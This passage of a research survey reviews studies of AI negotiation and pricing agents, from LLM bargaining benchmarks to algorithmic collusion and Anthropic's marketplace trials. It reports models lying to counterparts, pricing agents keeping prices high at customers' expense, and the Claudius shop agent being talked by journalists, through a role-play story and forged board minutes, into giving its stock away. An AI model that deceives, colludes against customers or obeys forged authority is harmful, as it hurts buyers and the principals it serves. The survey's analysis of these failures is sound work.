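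Suppose a country gains 10 from a project once two commitments are in place, but loses 2 by making the first. A program that evaluates only the current position rejects the first commitment, because that commitment alone brings only the loss. A program that assumes worthwhile projects will happen anyway also rejects it, because it predicts that the country will gain the 10 without taking the loss. A program that assumes others may act against the country's interests is more likely to accept an early loss to secure some progress. But when every commitment brings an immediate gain, evaluating only the current position can work well.

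Benac and colleagues found that none of these ways of estimating the future was best for every type of game. A commercial agent would have the same problem and would also have to guess the payoffs.

### Unaided models against an equilibrium

Researchers also use equilibria as a benchmark. They work out what rational players would do, then measure how close language models come without a solver.

An early test, *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), had two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra take turns making offers. When both sides knew each other's limits, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant as the seller's cost changed, as Rubinstein's model predicts. But the researchers had not given the language models a cost of delay. They inferred the models' patience from the agreed prices, so the test could confirm the pattern but could not show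 whether any particular price was right.

When the limits were private, the language models traded about 92% of the time, compared with an upper bound of around 74% in related theoretical models. This resembles the experiment in which people who could talk exceeded the theoretical maximum. In the theory, both sides hold out strategically, so a rate above the bound may mean that the language models conceded more readily than rational bargainers would.

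Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, study a harder problem, in which a buyer and a supplier negotiate a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows how strong demand will be. A buyer who expects high demand wants to pretend it will be low, and the supplier has to infer the truth from the offers. They computed a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for this game and compared it with 9,840 negotiations between language models. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5-mini (August 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

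The models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the surplus available to players with full information. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. If each round of delay shrinks the surplus by a tenth, a deal in the third round is worth 81% of the same deal in the first. In the study, delay reduced the possible surplus by 21% to 34%, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm would lose this much only if extra rounds were expensive for it.

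The least capable group of models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, a serious failure that is not visible in the average. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the companies' flagship models. A simple profit check before signing would catch these errors without any search.

More capable models created more surplus but did not always get more of it. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' flagships, keeping only 27% of the surplus. All the models faced the same strategic position, so these differences reflect how each model negotiates.

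The patience set by each agent's prompt had the strongest influence on the division, explaining 90% of the variation that the experiment's design produced. Rubinstein's model also rewards patience. A firm can therefore tell its agent to act more patiently than the firm is. However, the study's prompts gave the agents the payoff rules and the cost of delay, whereas real counterparts would have to work out how patient the agent was, and might doubt it.

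### Knowing what the other side wants

The supply-chain agents had to infer one hidden fact, whereas Cosentino and colleagues told agents about the other side and studied how they used the information. A buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The main experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (April 2025), and the team repeated them with DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). Neither model used a solver.

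A skilled seller who learns that the buyer badly wants an extended warranty would offer it in return for a higher price. In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but they often made concessions without getting enough in return. When only the seller had this information, the seller did worse than when neither side had it, and the buyer did better.

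To measure this, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two quantities for each new offer:

c = Σ_f max(0, d_f · Δ_f)  and  g = (1/K) · Σ_k sign(θ_k) · Δ_k.

Here Δ is the change in a term since the agent's previous offer. In the first formula, d_f is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of term f and −1 if it believes they want less, so c measures how far the offer moves towards the other side's wishes. In the second, θ_k is the weight the agent puts on each of its K most important terms, so g measures how far the offer moves towards the agent's own wishes.

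Suppose a seller cares most about the price and the down payment, and believes the buyer wants quicker delivery. The seller shortens the delivery time by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so c is 0.3. If it changes nothing else, g is zero because it gained nothing in return. If it also raises the price by 0.2, g is (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.1. The models' offers did not reliably combine a concession with a gain.

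The final deals depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. The team then required the agents to fill in a template before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-4 to predict the other player's move had been enough to make it take turns, but a car purchase with ten terms apparently requires more than a prompt of this kind. A solver given both sides' preferences could calculate which exchanges benefit the side it represents, but the experiment does not test this because the template planned only one exchange at a time.

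In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to locate such failures more precisely. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, replaces the second language model with a scripted counterpart that has a hidden reservation price, level of urgency and bargaining style. Because the researchers know the script, they can calculate a best response to it by working backwards from the last round. They tested 13 language-model agents in 1,800 negotiations each.

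The strongest models closed nearly all possible deals but differed in how much of the surplus they got. An agent that closes 98% of possible deals and gets 40% of the surplus in each earns 39% overall, while one that closes 90% and gets 60% earns 54%, although it would rank lower by deal rate.

The benchmark also splits an agent's shortfall into three parts by varying the information the agent receives. For example, an agent might earn 40 points unaided, 45 when given the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits, and 50 when given the traits themselves, while the calculated best response earns 60. Poor inference then accounts for 5 points of the shortfall and unavoidable uncertainty for another 5. The remaining 10 come from failing to use the available information, which is the kind of failure Cosentino and colleagues found. The calculated response is best only against the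 scripted counterpart, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, and a person would not follow a script.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

Bergemann and colleagues ran the largest head-to-head comparison of unaided models. They tested five models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3-0324. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The agents could send free-text messages, but only formal offers were binding, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether a price in a message was a real offer.

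The table shows each model's average share of the surplus when a worthwhile deal existed, counting a failed deal as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers usually did better, partly because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller and closed 95.6% of possible deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, yet had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate, 86.4%.

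No model had a solver or a search algorithm, but all received a prompt with expert advice, such as to start with an aggressive offer and make smaller and smaller concessions. The paper refers to Myerson and Satterthwaite's result but does not compute an equilibrium for its own game, so it ranks the models only against each other.

In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the right outcome was no deal. When o3 was the buyer, sellers still agreed to sell below their own limit in 5% of these cases. The rate was 11.5% when GPT-4.1 was the seller and 9.5% when Gemini 2.5 Flash was. Some of o3's apparent bargaining skill therefore depends on counterparts that can be persuaded to sell at a loss.

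Training can also improve a model's strategy without a solver. Bergemann and colleagues first trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, then brought the deal rate back up but reduced their share somewhat.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained Qwen3 buyer with 30 billion parameters scored 0.41 against a GPT-5.4 seller, while a GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18. The trained buyer reached a deal in only 75% of cases, but on better terms. Gemp and colleagues compared their solver with an untrained model, but given results like these, a firm choosing a system today would want to know whether the solver beats a trained one.

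### Whether simulated negotiators behave like people

A simulation could still help to predict human behaviour if the models negotiated roughly as people do. Stronger reasoning might make them less like people, since a model that looks for the best move may stop hesitating and compromising as people do. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, calls this a mismatch between a "solver", a language model used to find the best move, and a "sampler", a model used to reproduce the range of things people might do. None of his language models used a game solver in this report's sense.

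Andric had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided anything still open. He used four models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2. The agents reached agreement in one of 180 runs with reasoning switched off, and in none of 135 runs with reasoning switched on, an option only three of the models offer.

The outcomes were already implausible without reasoning, so reasoning did not make them less realistic. About a third of real negotiations over US regulations end in full consensus. Reasoning did change how the talks looked. In a scenario about electricity cuts, DeepSeek's agents softened their positions in 93% of runs and never followed the same path twice, but all 15 runs ended without agreement. Someone who read a few transcripts might easily have mistaken them for realistic negotiations.

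Holding out might have been sensible, since the parties lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority, but simple programs following textbook concession rules agreed in most runs under the same conditions. The language models also usually agreed when they kept short notes on concessions and open issues. With these notes, Gemini's agents agreed in 43 of 45 runs, which may be too often to be realistic. No people played the game, so the study can show that some behaviour is implausible, but not how people would have negotiated.

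*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people in the same negotiation over a house. The house is on sale for $240,000. The seller will accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between those limits. The researchers ran 100 negotiations between copies of each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. The typical price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Some of the model sellers revealed their lowest price early, although they had been told not to.

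The models also responded oddly to bargaining power. In one version, the buyer had a good alternative and plenty of time, which should have lowered the price, but copies of o4-mini settled at $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. They agreed on the same price when the seller was in a weak position. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models, too few to establish that, and Liang and Xu found that more capable models negotiated clearly better.

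In conversation, o4-mini also made up a competing option more often than people did, in 7% of negotiations compared with 3%. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, reports lie rates of 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with much lower rates for xAI's models. The two studies measure different things, so their numbers are not comparable. A score based only on price would count a successful lie as good bargaining, even though a person who later discovered it might not come back.

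### From model counterparts to human ones

A strategy can succeed in negotiations between models by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share. GPT-4.1 was sometimes talked into selling below its limit, which is unlikely to happen to someone selling her own bicycle. A human buyer may leave if the seller opens at three times his reservation price. The competitive agents in the Deal or No Deal trial had ranked near the top against other programs, but they earned less than the other agents when negotiating with people.

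Agreement between models is just as hard to interpret. Nearly all the supply-chain negotiations ended in a deal, whereas Andric's agents almost never reached one without notes and usually did with notes. The setting and the prompt can therefore matter more than any general willingness to compromise. The division of the surplus also depends on which models are negotiating. In the Yale tournament, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost evenly, while the seller got 68% when two copies of o3 negotiated. A firm can't infer from these figures what a human customer would accept.

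Running more simulations would not show whether the results hold for people. In a competition run by MIT researchers, entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other over 180,000 times. MIT Sloan reports that the agents followed some classic principles of human negotiation but also used tactics unique to bargaining between AI agents. With that many negotiations, researchers can measure precisely what works against other agents, but some of those tactics might fail with a person.

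Adding search could make the mismatch worse, because a search algorithm finds the best reply to whatever model of the counterpart it is given. An agent that practised against GPT-4.1-mini would learn that the seller of the house usually accepts $225,000, and would have no reason to offer more. People in the same negotiation expected about $230,000, so many of them would probably reject that offer.

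## Bidding and pricing algorithms in markets

In some respects, an auction is closer to poker than to a conversation. An agent that negotiates in words has to guess how people will interpret and answer them, while an auction leaves much less to guesswork. The rules fix who may bid, when bidding ends and what the winner pays, and a bid is a number, so nobody has to interpret it. It is also easy to measure how well a strategy does, because the winner's payoff is the value of the item minus the price, and similar auctions can take place thousands of times a day.

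The main difference from poker is that competitors in a market can all gain at once. Bidders in an auction can gain at the auctioneer's expense by all bidding low, and petrol stations in a town can gain at drivers' expense by all charging high prices. The drivers are not players in the stations' game, so an equilibrium between the stations doesn't protect them.

### Building a payoff table by simulation

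Even with fixed rules, most markets are too complicated to write out as a game. If a computer can simulate the market, however, researchers can build a smaller game from the results. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey more than twenty years of work with this method:

1. Choose a few candidate strategies.
2. Simulate every combination of them many times.
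3. Enter each strategy's average payoff in a table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Find a strategy that does better against that equilibrium, add it and repeat.

In Wellman and colleagues' main example, three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another. The highest bidder wins each item and pays their own bid, so bidding an item's full value earns nothing. Under each candidate strategy, a bidder bids a fixed fraction (30%, 50% or 70%) of what the next item would add to the value of their collection. Three bidders with three strategies produce 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. Wellman and colleagues simulated each of the ten 10,000 times. The table shows what one bidder earns when the other two use the same strategy.

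| Bidder's own fraction | Others bid 30% | Others bid 50% | Others bid 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If everyone bids 30%, each earns 51.5 and nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. It is also the only one. Wellman and colleagues then consider adding a fourth strategy, bidding 40%. It earns about 50.5 against two bidders who bid 30%, so everyone bidding 30% is still an equilibrium.

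The answer depends on details of the market, though, such as the number of bidders, because more competition makes it worthwhile to bid higher. With five bidders, each earns 37.6 if all bid 30%, but one who switched to 50% would earn 39.2.

An equilibrium of the table is an equilibrium only among the strategies researchers have tried. Adding strategies does not always bring it closer to an equilibrium of the full game. In one small example in the survey, the most a player could gain by deviating from the current solution rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as strategies are added, then drops to zero with the last one. Too few simulations can also produce equilibria that disappear with more data.

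The method can use any game solver for step 4. Most studies model the game as a plain table, but Konicki and colleagues kept the order of moves and the hidden information in their bargaining model. PSRO, the training loop behind the Deal or No Deal agents, is a version of the same method. All of this computation happens before the market opens, so it is not itself search.

### Tournaments between trading programs

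Researchers have used the method to analyse the Trading Agent Competition, a series of tournaments in which teams' programs trade in simulated markets. In the supply-chain game, each program runs a computer manufacturer for a simulated year, buying parts and selling computers. The teams developed their programs separately, so it was often unclear beforehand how the strategies would interact. According to Wellman and colleagues, an analysis of how the programs bought parts helped explain why the 2003 tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting.

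This kind of analysis can take a lot of computing time. One simulation of the supply-chain game took seven hours of processor time, and a strategy could look good just because customer demand was high in that run. Correcting for demand reduced the amount of simulation needed by up to 50%.

The method can also produce better trading programs. In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, as on a stock exchange. Schvartzman and Wellman repeatedly solved a table of strategies for such markets and used reinforcement learning to find a good response to the solution. Wellman and colleagues report that the resulting strategies beat earlier ones designed by hand. This is good evidence that game solvers can help design trading strategies, at least for markets made up of other programs. It does not show whether the programs would have gained from searching during play,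 or how they would do against people.

### How a price war can keep prices high

Price cutting hurts sellers but benefits their customers, so a program that learns to avoid it may help the seller using it at the expense of buyers. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each can charge either a low price or the high price that a single owner of both stations would choose. The table shows one station's daily profit.

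| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges the high price | $100 | $30 |
| Station charges the low price | $150 | $60 |

If they competed for only one day, each would charge the low price whatever the other did, and both would earn $60. But they compete every day. Suppose both charge the high price, but if either cuts it, both charge the low price for the next two days and then return to the high one. A station that cuts its price earns 150 + 60 + 60 = $270 over three days, compared with $300 if it keeps the high price. The threat is credible because a station that charged the high price alone during those two days would earn $30 a day instead of $60.

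As with the partners on a joint project, this works only if the stations care enough about the future. If each day counted half as much as the day before, cutting the price would be worth $195, compared with $175 for keeping it.

### Programs that learn to avoid price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could arrive at such strategies without instructions to collude or any way to communicate. Two simulated firms sold similar products. In every period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices, knowing what both firms had charged in the previous period.

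The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price after each pair of previous prices, 3,375 entries in all. After every period, it updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s stands for the previous prices, a for the price charged and π for the profit it earned. The last term is the best estimate available in the new situation s′. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and δ is the weight on the next period.

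Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and a firm earns 5 per period at the usual high price, which is worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 in the long run. The program's estimate for a price cut is also 100, and it tries one. The cut earns 8 at once, but the rival responds with low prices, a situation the program estimates is worth only 90. The new estimate for a cut is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 90), or about 99. If this happens repeatedly, the estimate falls towards 93.5, and the program learns to choose the high price without ever predicting what its rival would do.

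Once their behaviour had settled, the programs earned the competitive profit plus 70% to 90% of the gap between it and the monopoly profit, depending on the settings for learning and experimentation. At 85%, each petrol station would earn $94 a day.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the programs had not learned that a price cut would be profitable. They forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other usually cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their old prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the long-run profit of the firm that made it. Prices stayed close to the competitive level when the programs could not remember past prices or gave little weight to future profits. These results are strong evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

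Adding firms weakened the effect, but the programs still captured 64% of the possible extra profit with three firms and 56% with four. In earlier experiments with people, three sellers rarely coordinated this way and four or more almost never did, although they did in some later experiments.

The programs had learned to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired them with programs from other sessions, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, but the new pairs adapted to each other in less than a tenth of the original learning time. DORA had the same problem with new partners in Diplomacy. Calvano and colleagues note that practice at zero-sum board games carries over much better to new opponents.

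### Language models that set prices

Q-learning may be too slow to matter in practice. With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation. However, the experiment with new partners shows that such training would carry over only partly.

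Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, offer a stronger reply. They had two copies of GPT-4, with no special training, set prices in a similar market for 300 periods. The prompt told each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention collusion. After each period, each copy received both prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next decision.

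The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One stressed profit again, while the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. With the second prompt, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The first led to even higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A firm could therefore raise its prices well above the competitive level with a harmless-looking instruction.

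The models' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about the same amount. The replacements also erased everything else in the notes, but this alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

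A firm whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more than a rival using the other prompt, but two firms that both used the undercutting prompt earned less than two that both used the other. Similarly, aggressive bargaining in Deal or No Deal was effective mainly against accommodating counterparts.

The effect persisted when the experiment was repeated with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Given the first prompt, copies of the model charged an average of 1.79. The effect also occurs in auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders repeatedly competed for an item that was worth the same to both. When the prompt stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense. When it stressed that higher bids win more often, the profit was 0.6%.

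### What learning without search implies

None of these pricing agents used search. Once a Q-learning program has finished experimenting, it looks up the price with the highest estimated value in its table. The language models wrote plans, but no algorithm worked through possible prices and the rival's replies. The agents' profits therefore show that programs can do well in a repeated market without search, but are not evidence that search carries over from games.

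They do suggest what a searching agent might do. In the petrol example, a program that looked ahead only to the end of the day would cut its price, while one that looked three days ahead and correctly predicted retaliation would keep it high. Better search could therefore make high prices more stable, which would help the seller at the customers' expense. This would count as a success in a trial that measured only the seller's profit.

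### Evidence from real markets

Real markets are more complicated than these simulations. Calvano and colleagues varied costs, demand and the number of firms, but mostly one at a time. They also note that if a rival's costs can change without being observed, a price cut may just be a response to lower costs, and it is unclear how a program should react. Fish and colleagues found high prices with random changes in demand, products of unequal quality and different prompts for the two firms, but their customers still followed a formula.

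Pricing software is common. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, cited by Calvano and colleagues, found that more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing by 2015. The software's effect on competition is harder to establish, because firms rarely disclose how it works and prices can be high for many reasons. Fish and colleagues list research by Assad and others on German petrol stations among the empirical studies that support concern about pricing algorithms. They also cite Adams and others (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This suggests that AI pricing may raise markups, but firms whose markups were already growing may have been more likely to adopt it.

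Field experiments show more clearly how better prediction can affect customers, even without collusion. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites one in which Dubé and Misra used machine learning to set a personal price for each customer. They estimate that this raised expected profit by 19% compared with the best single price and reduced customers' total surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of customers got a lower price. In a different market, Anderson and Simester studied customers who had recently paid more for an item that was later discounted. Seeing deeper discounts reduced these customers' later orders by 14.8% over 28 months. A program that maximised profit on each sale separately would not account for this loss.

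Customers may increasingly use their own AI shopping agents, but this does not guarantee them better treatment. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on how platforms and sellers can separately learn to exploit these agents' biases, harming consumers without any agreement.

### When a pricing agent meets a buying agent

Two agents can also fail to trade when both follow a fair rule. Xie shows this in a theoretical model, in which a seller's agent sets a price and a buyer's agent decides whether to accept it. Each has its own estimate of what the item is worth to the buyer. The seller's rule leaves the buyer a share η of the value, according to the seller's estimate m_S. The buyer's agent insists on a share σ, according to its own estimate m_B. They can trade only if

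(1 − η) · m_S ≤ (1 − σ) · m_B.

Suppose a shop's agent and a buyer's agent are negotiating over a bicycle, and both must leave the buyer a surplus of 20% of its value. The shop's agent estimates the value at $450 and asks for $360. The buyer's agent estimates it at $400 and will pay no more than $320, so it refuses. If the shop would have accepted $300, both sides lose a worthwhile deal. Unlike in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, this can happen even if neither side misrepresents what it knows.

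Whether verification helps depends on what the agents disagree about. A mechanic's report supporting the shop's estimate might raise the buyer's limit of $320, but proof that the shop's agent followed its rule would not. If the report persuaded the buyer's agent that the bicycle was worth $450, the limit would rise to $360 and the sale would go through. But if both agents valued the bicycle at $400 and the shop's rule left the buyer only 10% of that value, the price would be $360 and the limit $320, and no evidence about the bicycle or the rule would close the gap.

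Verification can also work against the buyer, since evidence of a high value can justify a higher price. But a buyer who can check that the seller's agent shows restraint may not need such a strict limit. In one of Xie's numerical examples, verification leads the seller to commit to restraint instead of pricing flexibly, and the buyer to relax a strict limit. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before subtracting the cost of verification.

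In a repeated version of the model, an offer above the buyer's limit damages future business even if the buyer refuses it, as long as the buyer knows who made it. A seller that values future sales may therefore charge less than it could get today. Xie calculates the seller's best policy in advance, so the agents do not search during a sale.

These results are theoretical, and Xie reports no trials with real agents or people. Testing the model would require records of both agents' estimates, because researchers could not tell from the seller's records alone whether a refusal meant that the price was too high or that the buyer's agent had undervalued the item.

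## Marketplace trials in which AI agents trade for people

In most of the earlier experiments, agents bargained over points, simulated goods or prices in a formula. In a few recent trials, agents sold people's belongings, found them books or ran a shop with real stock. Language models made the decisions in these trials, and the organisers describe no game solver or look-ahead through offers and replies. The trials therefore do not test search, but they do show what an agent has to get right besides its bargaining moves, and so how much a better bargaining algorithm could add.

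### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a classified-ads market for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, also a Claude model. Each person had $100 to trade with, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus the money from their sales and minus the cost of their purchases.

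The agents negotiated in Slack, a workplace chat service. Software gave them turns in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. People could not step in once trading began, even to approve a purchase. In one negotiation, an agent looking for a bicycle was offered an old folding one for $75. It pointed to the worn tyres and bid $55, the seller's agent proposed $65, and they agreed on that price.

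Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants met and exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, and they learned which one after answering a survey about all four. In that run, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

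In the mixed runs, people were randomly assigned a model, so differences between the two groups are good evidence of the model's effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, possibly by chance |
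| Average fairness rating of deals | 4.05, against 4.06 for Haiku |

The two price estimates use the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. Half of all items sold for $12 or less, so an extra $2.68 is a lot. Opus sold the folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The stronger model clearly benefited the person it represented, but each extra dollar it gained on price came from the person on the other side. The additional deals may have created new surplus, or they may have been deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. Comparing the two groups within the same market cannot show which.

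People with the weaker agent hardly noticed the disadvantage. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Fairness ratings averaged near 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), but this doesn't show that individual deals were fair, because deals that cheated buyers and deals that cheated sellers would cancel out. Someone who gets $38 for a bicycle also can't know that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic could see the difference only because it had run the same market several times.

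Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explains nearly all of the difference. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. Prompts about patience had much more effect in Liang and Xu's simulations, perhaps because those prompts also spelled out the payoffs and the cost of delay.

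The participants were all colleagues who had volunteered and who traded with money from their employer, and the market was not especially competitive. The trial also did not include a run in which the same people bargained for themselves. It therefore shows that agents can complete ordinary sales without supervision, and that one model does better than another, but not whether either does better than the person it traded for would have. Still, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

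### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled follow-up trial. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each employee on a trading floor, where it pitched, haggled and struck deals with the other agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

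Participants also ranked ten books by how much each interested them, which gave Anthropic a record of their preferences that did not depend on their agents' guesses. Project Deal had lacked such a record. The researchers scored each agent by comparing its ranking with its person's for every pair of books. The agents put the same book ahead in 61% of the 45 pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it probably is, but the typical agent still got about 18 pairs wrong.

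The agents traded well, but the market still fell short, which Anthropic attributes mostly to what they did not know about their participants. When the researchers reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal.

### Why search cannot repair a wrong objective

Even perfect search gives bad results if its payoffs are wrong. Suppose a reader values a novel at 10, a biography at 6 and a cookbook at 2. After a short chat, her agent scores the cookbook 9, the biography 6 and the novel 3. If the agent bargains perfectly, it gets her the cookbook, worth 2 to her. If it bargains so badly that it gets one of the three at random, the book is worth 6 to her on average. Because the agent ranks the books in the reverse of her order, every improvement in its trading makes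 her worse off.

The agents in Project Swap were right about their person's preferences more often than wrong, so good trading did help them. If such an agent could choose freely between two of the ranked books, drawn at random, it would take the one its person preferred 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only learning more about the person could raise that 61%, since even perfect bargaining would not change it.

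In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well but missed that a second snowboard was worth little to him. A search algorithm using the same estimate of the snowboard's value to him might have negotiated a lower price, but it would still have bought the snowboard.

Search could help with part of this problem if the agent could ask its principal questions. Suppose an agent can buy a snowboard for $50. It estimates a 70% chance that the board is worth $80 to its principal and a 30% chance that he already has one and would get nothing from another. Buying at once gains 0.7 × 80 − 50 = $6 on average. Asking first, and buying only if he needs one, gains 0.7 × (80 − 50) = $21 on average. A program that looked ahead would ask, because asking raises the expected gain by $15. The agents in Project Deal, however,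 had no way to go back to their principals. Even with a way to ask, an agent that put the chance of his already owning a snowboard at zero would find no reason to do so, because asking would add nothing to its expected gain.

### A shop that gave away its stock

An agent can also start with the right objective and lose it during the conversation. In mid-November 2025, Claudius, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, began running a small shop in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked its shelves, describes the three weeks that followed in a first-hand report that To Vima also carried. Claudius ordered the goods, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs intended the shop as a stress test and wanted customers to try to outwit the agent.

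Nearly 70 journalists had access to Claudius. One of them spent more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius then announced a day when everything was free. Another demanded that it stop charging, citing a made-up company rule, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

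For a second attempt, Anthropic switched to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added another agent as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while, Claudius turned down requests for discounts. Then the reporter with the Soviet story produced forged board minutes that supposedly suspended the chief executive's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told the chief executive, which gave in after some discussion, and everything was free again.

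Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as the conversation grew longer. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

Claudius used no game solver, and whether one would have helped depends on how it got its payoffs. A program that calculated profit from its own accounts would have rejected a price of zero, however convincing the story. But in a system like Gemp and colleagues', a language model estimates the payoffs, so forged minutes could change them. The solver would then calculate correctly, from false payoffs, that the shop should give everything away.

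Some of these mistakes don't require a clever customer. In the shop that Claudius had earlier run in Anthropic's office, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost. A simple comparison of price and cost would have caught both errors without any search.

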